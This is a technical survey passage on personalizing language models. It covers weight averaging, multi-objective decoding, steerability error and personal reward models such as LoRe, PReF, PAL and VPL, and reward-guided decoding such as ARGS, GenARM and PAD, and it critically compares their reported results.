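Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually fails. Rame and colleagues start both copies from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close together. They expected the averaged model's rewards to be at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two copies' rewards, and their experiments supported this. For news summaries, they trained one copy of LLaMA-7B for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Varying the mixing weight λ₁ from 0 to 1 produced about the same range of trade-offs as training a new model for each weighting of the two rewards.

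Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, mix the copies' token probabilities. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), runs the copies side by side and chooses the token s that maximizes

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂,

where π₁(s) and π₂(s) are the probabilities that the two copies give to s, and the user's settings w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

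This rule follows from the formula behind DPO. A copy trained ideally on the reward r₁ gives an answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r₁/β), and the same holds for r₂. The ideal model for the mixed reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ gives it a probability proportional to

π₀ × exp(r₁/β)^w₁ × exp(r₂/β)^w₂.

Replacing exp(r₁/β) with π₁/π₀ and exp(r₂/β) with π₂/π₀ leaves π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂, because the powers of π₀ cancel when w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The derivation applies to whole answers, so using it to choose one token at a time is an approximation.

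Suppose one copy favors brevity and the other technical detail. Nora's settings are 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, and the engineer's are the reverse. Both summaries have reached "costs rose," and the next token is either a period or "by."

| Next token | Brevity copy | Detail copy | Mixed for Nora | Mixed for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| "by" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

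Nora's value for the period is 0.6^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.42. Her sentence ends there, while the engineer's continues with a figure. With weight averaging, a weight of 0.30 in the brevity copy and 0.50 in the detail copy becomes 0.34 for Nora and 0.46 for the engineer. Each merged model then computes its own probabilities.

A merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy, but Nora and the engineer each need a different merged model. MOD serves both users from the same two copies, but has to run both copies for every token. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory this takes by storing the copies as low-rank adapters. In both merging and MOD, the settings are shares of a fixed total, so raising the setting for brevity always lowers the one for detail. SteerLM's labels don't have this restriction.

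MOD usually gives better results than merging. With equal settings for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Shi and colleagues also proved that the best model for a mixed reward is not always a weighted average of the copies. On the HelpSteer data, MOD had an average score of 59.5 and the merged model 57.8. There was little room for steering in that test, because the copy trained for verbosity scored 44.9 on verbosity, barely above the 44.4 scored by the copy trained for helpfulness.

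MOD can also use negative settings, which reverse an attribute. When Shi and colleagues used negative settings for harmlessness, MOD's answers became steadily more harmful, while a merged model eventually just repeated one word. An operator who lets users choose settings therefore has to limit the range.

### Eight simulated users

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested weight averaging on combinations of preferences in *Personalized Soups*. They used six profiles, the same ones as the later test of P-RLHF, which form three opposed pairs, such as concise or exhaustive. Choosing one profile from each pair gives eight simulated users. They trained a separate copy of Tulu-7B for each profile on GPT-4's labels, then averaged the weights of the three matching copies for each user.

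The main alternative, prompted multi-objective training, uses one model for all eight combinations of preferences. Each prompt states three preferences, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for satisfying them. The other methods include supervised training on each preference separately and prompting without additional training.

For each of 50 prompts and eight users, a judge compared two answers on each of the three preferences. An answer scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the answer with a positive total won the comparison. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge first, then hired 24 crowdworkers. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, leaving out ties.

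| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Supervised training on the preferences | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

Comparing the two methods directly, GPT-4 chose Personalized Soups over prompted training 53.0% of the time, while the crowdworkers chose prompted training 56.2% of the time. With at most 400 comparisons, the margin of error is at least about five percentage points, so GPT-4's preference could be chance and the crowdworkers' preference is barely outside the margin. Both judges ranked the two methods above ordinary RLHF and an untrained prompt, though GPT-4 put prompted training less than one point ahead of the untrained prompt.

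Two features of the experiment make even this result less certain. Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to decide when to stop training, which probably favors the methods that use reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers also judged answers against assigned preferences, not their own.

Satisfying particular preferences traded off against general quality. When GPT-4 judged only which answer was better in general, ordinary RLHF did best, Personalized Soups scored close to the original model, and the untrained prompt scored well below it.

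Mixing is practical because it scales. Ten opposed pairs of preferences produce 1,024 possible combinations, but a developer needs only 20 copies of the model to cover them. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy style and a sarcastic one, Personalized Soups required two new copies, whereas they retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 chose Personalized Soups 59.1% of the time.

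### Several settings at once

Win rates are weak evidence of whether a setting changes only its own attribute. Many earlier datasets are also poor tests of this because they only combine yes-or-no attributes, according to *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025). The paper introduces questions to answer in six tones or ten rhetorical styles.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured steering error in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, word variety and length from 0 to 1. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the scores the user wanted and the scores of the new text.

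Suppose Nora's report scores 0.8 for length and 0.6 for formality. She wants a length of 0.3 and the same formality, but the model returns text with a length of 0.4 and a formality of 0.3. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Length changed by 0.4 instead of the requested 0.5, a 20% shortfall that Chang and colleagues call miscalibration. The unwanted change in formality is a side effect, which they measure as a share of the total movement, here 0.3 / √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.6.

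The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change up to three attributes by amounts described with words such as "slightly" or "much." GPT-4.1 had the lowest median error for a single attempt, 0.429, compared with 0.770 for random scores. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452 and a median side effect of 0.718, so most of its movement was typically in directions nobody had requested. Larger models came closer to the requested changes but had nearly as many side effects. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, and current ones may do better.

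Some of the side effects follow correlations in ordinary writing. Difficult texts are often formal, and when Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for a more difficult text, it made the text more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Nora's request for plain, informal summaries would be easier to meet than a lawyer's request for formal letters in simple sentences.

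More detailed prompts improved the amount of change, but the side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better but took more computation. With four attempts, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404, but each further doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

Reinforcement learning that penalized steering error worked better. Chang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on difficulty and formality alone, and the model's mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts without training. Mean side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. However, the untrained model's figure is misleadingly low because it copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects.

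Chang and colleagues also report that training closed the gap in side effects between requests in the same direction and requests in opposite directions, and they take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose for requests in the same direction, from 0.216 to 0.322. They barely changed for requests in opposite directions, from 0.330 to 0.317.

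### Preferences outside the list

Named settings have practical advantages over a personal module. Nora can read that her verbosity is 1 and change it to 2, which she couldn't do with the four million numbers in a LoRA. The operator stores a few numbers or a sentence for her and trains no weights. She can also choose her settings on her first day, without any history. Zhang and colleagues note that assigning people to shared personas also works for those with little data, though it is less precise than personalizing for each user.

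The main objection is that a list omits whatever its makers didn't think of, such as Nora's habit of ending every summary with a question. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the preferences in advance and that real people's preferences may fall outside such a list and change over time. A developer can add another specialized copy, but Castillo and colleagues point out that adding a code to a model pretrained with hand-picked codes would mean pretraining it again. A model like Janus accepts any sentence, so Nora could ask for a closing question, but only if she has noticed the habit and thinks to mention it.

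In PRISM, people's stated values were weakly linked to the reasons for their actual choices, which suggests that people can't always describe their own preferences. Lee and colleagues leave open how to turn preferences implicit in past conversations into a system message.

One reply is to infer the settings from what people choose. Rame and colleagues test different mixtures on sample requests and keep the one that scores best for the user, with no further training. For Nora, an operator could generate summaries at brevity settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ask her which she likes best. At that spacing, two attributes require 11 mixtures, but five require 1,001, far more than anyone would rate. The operator would then have to ask Nora to rate a small random selection or use a reward model to rate the mixtures in her place.

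Written preferences can also be inferred from choices. Xie and colleagues describe work by Balepur and colleagues (2025) in which one language model infers a persona from a user's choices and another learns to adapt its answers to such personas. Nora could then read the inferred description and correct it. But if she has compared only short summaries with long ones, her choices contain no evidence about closing questions. Inferring settings also can't add an attribute that the model doesn't support, so other methods learn the dimensions of a reward from people's choices, although those dimensions don't have readable names.

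## Guiding text generation with a personal reward

An operator can also steer the base model with a personal reward r(x, y, u) by first learning the reward from the user's choices and then applying it during generation.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy. Few people will make that many, so the methods below learn most of the reward from other users.

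### Shared rewards and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build each user's reward from a small set of shared reward functions. With three of them,

r(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + w₃R₃(x, y).

The functions R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the same for everyone, but each user has their own weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose R₁ happened to measure brevity, R₂ plain wording and R₃ technical detail. The four-sentence summary of the water report scores 2, 1 and 0, and the 400-word summary scores 0, 0 and 3.

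| User | Weights | Reward, short summary | Reward, long summary | Chance of preferring the short one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 77% |
| The engineer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 11% |

LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) can be pictured as a table with a row for every user and a column for every possible answer, where each cell contains that user's reward for that answer. The formula makes this table the product of two thin ones, much as LoRA does with a change to a weight matrix. Nobody could list all the answers, so LoRe computes the shared rewards from the text. An existing, frozen reward model turns the prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a trained matrix A turns those into the shared rewards. With eight shared rewards, A would contain 32,768 numbers shared by all users, and each user would need eight more.

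Training fits A and all the users' weights together. For a pair in which the user preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ( w · [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)] ),

where w lists the user's weights and R the shared rewards. Bose and colleagues average this loss over each user's pairs before adding up the users, so people with many pairs don't dominate. For a newcomer, they keep A fixed and minimize the same loss over the weights alone. This is an easy problem, since it has few unknowns and no false minimum where the search could get stuck.

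However, LoRe can only express tastes that the shared rewards measure. If a closing question doesn't affect any of them, no choice of weights will capture Nora's habit. LoRe also doesn't allow negative weights, so a shared reward for humor can't represent a dislike of jokes, which would need a separate shared reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues use nearly the same formula in PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), but they allow negative weights and penalize large ones. They found that training the shared rewards and the weights together gave unstable results, so they get a starting point by arranging the training choices in a matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and factoring it with a singular value decomposition.

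This works best when many people judge the same pairs, but PRISM participants almost never did because each had their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues instead had GPT-4o play the participants and collected about 110,000 simulated choices. Their PRISM results are therefore based on these simulated choices rather than the participants' own ratings.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each answer, it updates the weights and picks the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Once Nora has shown that she prefers short responses, another question about length would reveal little, so the next pair might differ in formality. With 15 questions chosen this way, the reward predicted simulated users' choices as well as it did with more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 answers are enough.

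The shared rewards are unlabeled after training, but people can sometimes work out what they measure. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers at both ends of each main dimension and asked how they differed. Its labels included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which matched traits used to create the data.

### Ideal points and latent codes

In *PAL* (2024), Chen, Rege and colleagues start from a model that the psychologist Coombs proposed for human preferences. Each user has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it:

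r(x, y, u) = −(distance between y and the user's ideal point)².

PAL makes each ideal point a weighted average of a few shared prototypes so that the method works with little data. For a new user, PAL again has to learn only the weights, and a user with no data can start from the average of all known users. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so Nora's could differ between summaries and birthday messages.

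With an ideal point, a text can be too short as well as too long. P-RLHF produced empty summaries for people who had always chosen the shorter text. If Nora's ideal length were 60 words, a 50-word summary would be at a squared distance of 100 from it, an empty one at 3,600 and a 400-word one at 115,600. PAL measures distance in a learned space, not in words, and like P-RLHF it would still need evidence of what Nora finds too short.

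*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (VPL; Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts to a new user without fitting new parameters. An encoder takes some of the user's preference pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, the latent code. A shared reward model then scores answers given z. As in LatentPersonal, the loss combines prediction error with a penalty for storing information in the code.

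Poddar and colleagues also note that choices between two answers give little information about the scale of a user's rewards, so one user's may range from −1 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10. They add a step that keeps the rewards within a common range. Scale also matters in the second stage, because a reward with a wider range steers the model more strongly.

A written description of a user's preferences can replace a latent code, which people can't read. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to summarize what a user likes and a reward model to score answers given that summary. The summaries also work as prompts for other models. When GPT-4o was given a summary, its answers won 72% of comparisons with its default answers.

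### How well the rewards predict choices

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe, PAL and VPL with a single reward fitted to everyone's choices. The table gives reward accuracy on new pairs from people whose earlier choices were in the training data.

| Reward | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 86.3% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
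| PAL | 85.0% | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| LoRe | 94.3% | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The test's design made LoRe's large lead in the first column almost inevitable. Bose and colleagues simulated users by taking weighted averages of ten existing reward models, with nonnegative weights that summed to 1, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. Among real people, LoRe beat the single reward by three points on summaries and seven on PRISM. PAL matched LoRe on PRISM for users seen in training, and LoRe did better only for new users.

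PAL did much worse in Shenfeld and colleagues' test, which used 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as concise and formal. GPT-4o played each user and chose between an answer selected with the learned reward and an unpersonalized one. With five choices from each new user, PReF won 77% of comparisons, VPL 78% and PAL 56%. With 20 choices, PReF rose to 85% and PAL to 61%, but VPL stayed at the 80% it had reached with ten. Bose and colleagues likewise found that VPL's codes hardly changed as they added examples. An encoder is convenient when a user has made only a few choices, but fitting weights makes better use of a longer record.

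Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an AI system. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But the same kind of simulated user made PReF's training choices and judged the results, which favors PReF, and the results might differ if people judged the answers themselves.

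### PReF's test with volunteers

In a smaller study, Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers judge answers. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, although the chart of individual results covers only 25 of them. Each person saw two answers to each of 30 prompts and chose the better one or neither. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights. The other 15 were the test, and participants didn't know about the switch from learning to testing.

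The test paired GPT-4o's default answer with a personalized revision of it. GPT-4o had revised the default answer in many styles, and one of the revisions was chosen using the person's reward. The shared rewards came entirely from simulated users.

Participants chose the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, probably because some participants preferred the personalized answer almost every time while others were close to indifferent.

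This is good evidence that people liked the selected answers, but weaker evidence that the selection suited each person. A second draft may be better than a first for any reader, or most of these volunteers may have liked the same style. A fairer baseline would be a revision picked with another participant's weights. The test also doesn't cover token-by-token steering, since GPT-4o wrote every revision in full before the reward was used to choose one.

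### Adding the reward to each token's score

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply a reward while the model writes. At each step, their method takes the k tokens that the base model considers most likely and gives each candidate token v the score

score(v) = log P(v | text so far) + λ × r(text so far followed by v).

The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats. With λ = 0, the base model generates text as usual.

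Suppose Nora's summary begins "The report finds that" and the base model gives "expenditure" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "costs" a probability of 0.3. Her reward is 0 for "expenditure" and 1 for "costs".

| Next token | Log probability | Reward | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "expenditure" | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| "costs" | −1.20 | 1 | −0.70 | −0.20 |

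At λ = 0.5 the model still writes "expenditure," but at λ = 1 it writes "costs." The switch happens at λ = 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the model considers "expenditure" twice as likely as "costs." A second version of ARGS samples from the scores instead of taking the highest. If these were the only two candidates, this version would choose "costs" 58% of the time at λ = 1.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ that works for Nora may be too high for someone whose rewards are on a larger scale. Developers also adjust λ by task. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used ARGS for comparison and set λ to 0.5 on four benchmarks and 1.0 on a fifth, with 25 candidates per token.

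Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness rather than personal rewards. Using LLaMA-7B, ten candidates and λ = 1.5, they raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided and graded the text, so some increase was almost certain. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the guided answers at least as good as the greedy ones 64.3% of the time. When λ was too large, the answers became less coherent and even the reward fell. Using 40 candidates instead of ten made little difference, which is useful because the reward model has to score every candidate.

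### Scoring unfinished text

ARGS uses a reward model to score fragments such as "The report finds that costs," although the model was trained only on complete answers.

Nora's preference for short summaries illustrates the problem. At any step, all k candidates make the text one token longer, so its current length gives no reason to choose among them, even though one token may end the sentence while another opens a long clause. Her preference for a closing question is even harder to apply, since most of the summary contains no sign of whether one will follow.

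An operator can complete the text after each candidate and score the results, but this is slow. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that Transfer-Q, a method of this kind, took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS. Transfer-Q added only 20 tokens to each candidate, so it too was usually scoring unfinished answers.

GenARM trains a reward that is already divided among the tokens. It uses a second language model, with token probabilities πᵣ, and defines the reward of an answer as

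r(x, y) = log πᵣ(t₁ | x) + log πᵣ(t₂ | x, t₁) + log πᵣ(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) + …

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. The pairs still compare whole answers, but the model can lower the loss only by giving higher probabilities to tokens that tend to appear in preferred ones. During generation, it supplies a reward for every possible next token in one pass:

P(next token) ∝ P(next token in the base model) × πᵣ(next token)^(1/β).

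Restricting rewards to log probabilities might seem to limit what they can express, but in theory it doesn't. Take any reward r and replace it with

log[ exp r(x, y) / Z(x) ],

where Z(x) is the sum of exp r(x, y) over all answers y. This is the log of a probability, and it differs from r only by log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to the prompt and so changes no Bradley-Terry prediction. The proof covers complete answers, and applying the rule to one token at a time is an approximation, as it is in MOD.

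On 300 prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers to those of ARGS 65% of the time and preferred ARGS's answers 26% of the time. GenARM also matched a model trained with DPO, winning 48% of comparisons and losing 45%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens. In another test, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter base model achieved over 70% of the improvement gained by training the larger model with DPO. ARGS often produced gibberish in this test as its answers grew longer.

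To personalize generation, Xu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each dimension and give each one an exponent set by the user. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, this gave better trade-offs than Rewarded soups. But each added dimension requires running another model at each token. *PARM* (2025) therefore uses one reward model for all the dimensions. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM combines parts of that model's parameters in proportions set by the user's preferences.

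### PAD and preferences absent from training

*PAD*, short for Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time, also uses a single reward model. In this 2024 paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues start from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one before and one after training on preference pairs. For each candidate token v, the system computes features

f(v) = log π̂(v) − log π̂₀(v),

which measure how much the training raised or lowered the token's probability. The reward model also reads a written preference, such as a wish for humorous answers, and turns it into a vector of weights w. The next token is the one with the highest

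log P(v) + β × w · f(v).

Only w changes between users. It comes from a description in words, not from the user's choices, so Nora would have to state her preference or have another system infer it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested PAD on harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, three preferences included in its training. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's. The table gives the average win rate over the three preferences.

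| Method | P-Soups prompts, one preference at a time | P-Soups prompts, all three together | HelpSteer2 prompts, one at a time | HelpSteer2 prompts, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the prompt | 78% | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| MetaAligner, which rewrites answers | 77% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| MOD | – | 74% | – | 59% |
| Personalized Soups | – | 81% | – | 68% |
| PAD | 84% | 78% | 80% | 69% |

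The 84% that the paper emphasizes comes from an unequal comparison, because most of PAD's competitors had to satisfy all three preferences at once. On equal terms, PAD came second on both sets of prompts, though unlike Personalized Soups it doesn't need specialized copies of the language model. PAD's advantage was larger when reward models did the scoring. Its average score for one preference at a time rose from 0.32 to 1.28, but humor accounted for 84% of that increase. Of the three preferences, only humor tests personal taste much, since few people want unhelpful or harmful answers.

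In a second test, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used preferences that were not part of training. They combined three new dimensions (expert or elementary, informative or concise, creative or factual) into eight preferences, and PAD had a higher win rate than prompting and MetaAligner on all eight. Some of these preferences may not have been entirely new, because the training data included HelpSteer2, which has ratings for complexity and verbosity.

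The researchers wrote each of the eight new preferences as a short description, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers matched it. The test had no users, so it can't show whether new users would have chosen these answers. Even for written preferences, the paper's theory guarantees good results only when the new weights are close to some that the model has already learned to handle.

PAD works with other base models without retraining the reward model. It won 75% to 85% of comparisons when used with four of them, although Llama-2-7B-chat's humor score fell. Generation took two to three times as long as greedy decoding and needed about 17 GB of extra memory.

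### Choosing among complete answers

In best-of-N sampling, the base model writes N complete answers, the reward scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer, so the reward never has to score unfinished text. This also works when the operator can't see a model's token probabilities, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues selected among finished revisions from GPT-4o. The method requires N generations for each answer the user sees. It also can't produce anything better than the best of those N answers, so if none of the summaries ends with a question, Nora won't get one that does.

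*Rethinking Personalized Generation* examines how much a model's output could improve by selecting among many answers. On nine datasets, including LaMP's headlines, paper titles and tweets, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 answers to each request with information about the user in its prompt. An oracle then picked the answer with the highest ROUGE-L against the user's own text. The oracle's score kept rising as the number of answers increased to 64. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. The paper concludes that the base model can already write well-personalized answers and that the difficulty is finding them.

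Part of the oracle's gain must be luck. Even if 64 answers suited a user equally well, one would still share the most words with the reference text, and a larger pool would make a high score more likely. The paper's figures support this, since ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, agreed on the best answer in only 12% to 37% of pools. The room for real improvement is therefore smaller than the oracle's score suggests.

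The paper's own selector is a small network with about 2.8 million parameters. It predicts an answer's ROUGE-L from three of the base model's vectors, which represent the request, the user's profile and the answer, so it doesn't need to process the text again. It needs no preference pairs and no training for individual users. With 64 answers to choose from, it beat all four general reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on every dataset. Its selections also had the highest BLEU, so it had learned more than the quirks of ROUGE-L. A general reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better, but a 30-million-parameter version of the small network achieved 45% to 94% of that model's gain.

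The small network can also steer a single answer as the base model writes it. It raises the scores of tokens that should lead to a better prediction, but only when the next token is uncertain under the base model. On most datasets, this did about as well as picking the best of one to four answers, while generating only one. For headlines, it did worse than a single random answer.

Finally, the researchers compared their small network with LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL on explaining why a product or place suits a particular person. These four methods learned personal rewards from pairs built from up to eight of each user's past items. On Amazon products, the small network had a ROUGE-L score of 0.264, compared with 0.263 for VPL, 0.260 for both PAL and PReF, and 0.250 for LoRe. When the researchers gave each user another user's fitted weights or code, no method's score changed by more than 0.0008.

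In this test, the personal part of the rewards had almost no effect. According to the paper, this is because the user's profile was already in the prompt, so every candidate was personalized before selection began. The pairs may also have contributed, because they recorded which text had the higher ROUGE-L rather than which one the user preferred. Weights trained on users' real choices might make more difference. An operator can check by repeating the swap. If Nora's answers are just as good with the engineer's weights, her own weights are not worth collecting.

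## Testing and combining the approaches on the same users

A personal reward can predict a user's choices without changing the text that the user receives. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL on the same people's choices and, where the method allowed it, used the rewards to guide the same language models with ARGS. For comparison, they also tested shared rewards, the soft-prompt method P-DPO and retrieval prompting.

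### Three datasets and three measures

The results are for new users. Each personal reward adapted to some of a new user's choices and had to predict the rest.

| Dataset | Users in training | Choices from each | New users | Choices from each | Language models guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 10 | 2,097 | 31 | 100 | SmolLM2, 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 22 | 139 | 15 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion |
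| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 49 | 126 | 49 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion |

Reward accuracy tests the reward alone, on complete answers. A second measure, policy accuracy, tests the reward together with the model it guides. It adds up the ARGS scores of all the tokens in an answer,

score(y) = sum over tokens of [log P(token) + λ × r(text up to that token)],

and counts how often the preferred answer has the higher total. Both measures only rank answers that already exist. For the third, the guided model writes its own answer, and ROUGE compares it with what the user wrote.

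The third measure requires people's texts as well as their choices, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from LaMP's paper-title task. The preferred answer is the researcher's own title, and the rejected one is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. They first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but a very simple classifier could distinguish these from the researchers' own titles by traces of machine writing.

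Human-written alternatives remove that shortcut, but a reward can often still identify the right title by how well it fits the abstract, without any information about the researcher. The pairs in Pref-LaMP are therefore weak evidence of personal taste, and a shared reward should do well on them.

### Ranking Reddit summaries and PRISM answers

On the Reddit summaries, an accurate reward usually did not make the guided model accurate. The policy accuracies in this table are for the largest model.

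| Reward | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM, shared by all users | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| No reward | – | 64.6% |

PAL had the most accurate reward, but Rezk and colleagues could not use it to guide a model token by token. Among the others, only LoRe beat the unguided model. Kendall's τ between the two kinds of accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Only eight methods had both scores, so these correlations are imprecise.

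The published formulas also average the log probabilities over an answer's tokens for the unguided model but sum them for the guided ones. Summing tends to favor short answers, which may partly explain why so many guided models did worse than the unguided one.

LoRe is a clear exception to the general failure. Its policy accuracy was about 81% with all three language models, close to its reward accuracy, so the reward must have largely decided the ranking. But the experiment didn't evaluate any summaries written with LoRe, so it can't show whether the new users would have liked them.

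On PRISM, the shared reward predicted choices better than every personal one. Its accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for PReF, 70.7% for PAL, 68.4% for VPL and 67.2% for the better of two versions of LoRe. These figures use only one pair from each new user. With all the test pairs, the shared reward had a smaller lead, at 64.5% compared with 62.7% for PReF and 62.5% for PAL.

The methods ranked differently on policy accuracy on PRISM. VPL beat the shared reward by 1.9 points when guiding the smallest model and by 1.2 points with the next smallest, but fell slightly behind with the two larger models. With 139 pairs, even a 1.9-point lead amounts to fewer than three choices, so neither method clearly won.

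These results conflict with the LoRe paper, which reported that LoRe beat a single reward model on PRISM by seven points for people in its training data. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its PRISM results because of data preparation problems. However, they also changed the method. The original starts from an existing reward model, while they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model without starting from one.

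For the new test, PReF was also changed to score one answer at a time and trained on PRISM's real ratings instead of simulated choices. The test is more realistic, but a poor result doesn't contradict PReF's results on the data it was designed for. The methods' developers do not appear to have published a reply.

### Different rewards with nearly identical results

The study tests a guided model's writing only on the titles in Pref-LaMP. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

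| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval prompting, eight examples | – | – | 0.489 |
| Eight random examples from the user | – | 74.7% | 0.474 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 0.460 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 0.460 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 0.458 |
| No guidance | – | – | 0.455 |
| GenARM, shared | 83.9% | 72.1% | 0.452 |
| LoRe, parts trained in turn | 85.0% | 66.5% | 0.411 |
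| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 0.376 |

LoRe was the best personal reward, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.4597. The shared reward scored 0.4596, although it had predicted the researchers' choices far more accurately. Their scores were also within 0.001 of each other with the three smaller models. This suggests that the small gain over the unguided model has little to do with what either reward had learned about users. The gain might come from another effect of the guided decoder, which could be tested by running it with a meaningless reward.

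Some of the low scores come from unstable training. VPL's ROUGE-1 had a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs, so at least one run probably failed badly. An operator would have to check each trained reward before using it.

Retrieval prompting scored 0.029 higher than the best personal reward, but only larger models benefited from the examples. At 0.5 billion parameters, retrieval scored 0.400, below both the unguided model (0.403) and LoRe (0.414). It still trailed LoRe at 1.5 billion but overtook it at 3 billion. Using more than eight examples improved the results further.

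Part of the gain from retrieval may come from the model learning how to write paper titles in general. The base models weren't specifically trained to do this, and the eight examples show both what paper titles look like and how one researcher writes them. Randomly chosen examples from the same researcher produced more than half of the gain. Testing examples from another researcher would separate the two effects, but Rezk and colleagues didn't do this.

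They also used each reward to compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones. The shared reward scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, and GenARM did so up to 100% of the time. Among the personal rewards, the highest figure was 97.0%, for the version of LoRe whose parts were trained in turn. Yet that version's titles were less like the researchers' own than unguided titles were. These win rates are not evidence that guidance improved the titles, because the same reward guided and judged the text, as in the original test of ARGS.

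None of the usual measures predicted which rewards produced better titles. Kendall's τ with ROUGE-1 was between −0.19 and −0.02 for reward accuracy, policy accuracy and these self-judged win rates. ROUGE is also imperfect, but a developer who picks a reward only by its accuracy has no good reason to expect better text.

### The soft prompt's missing model size

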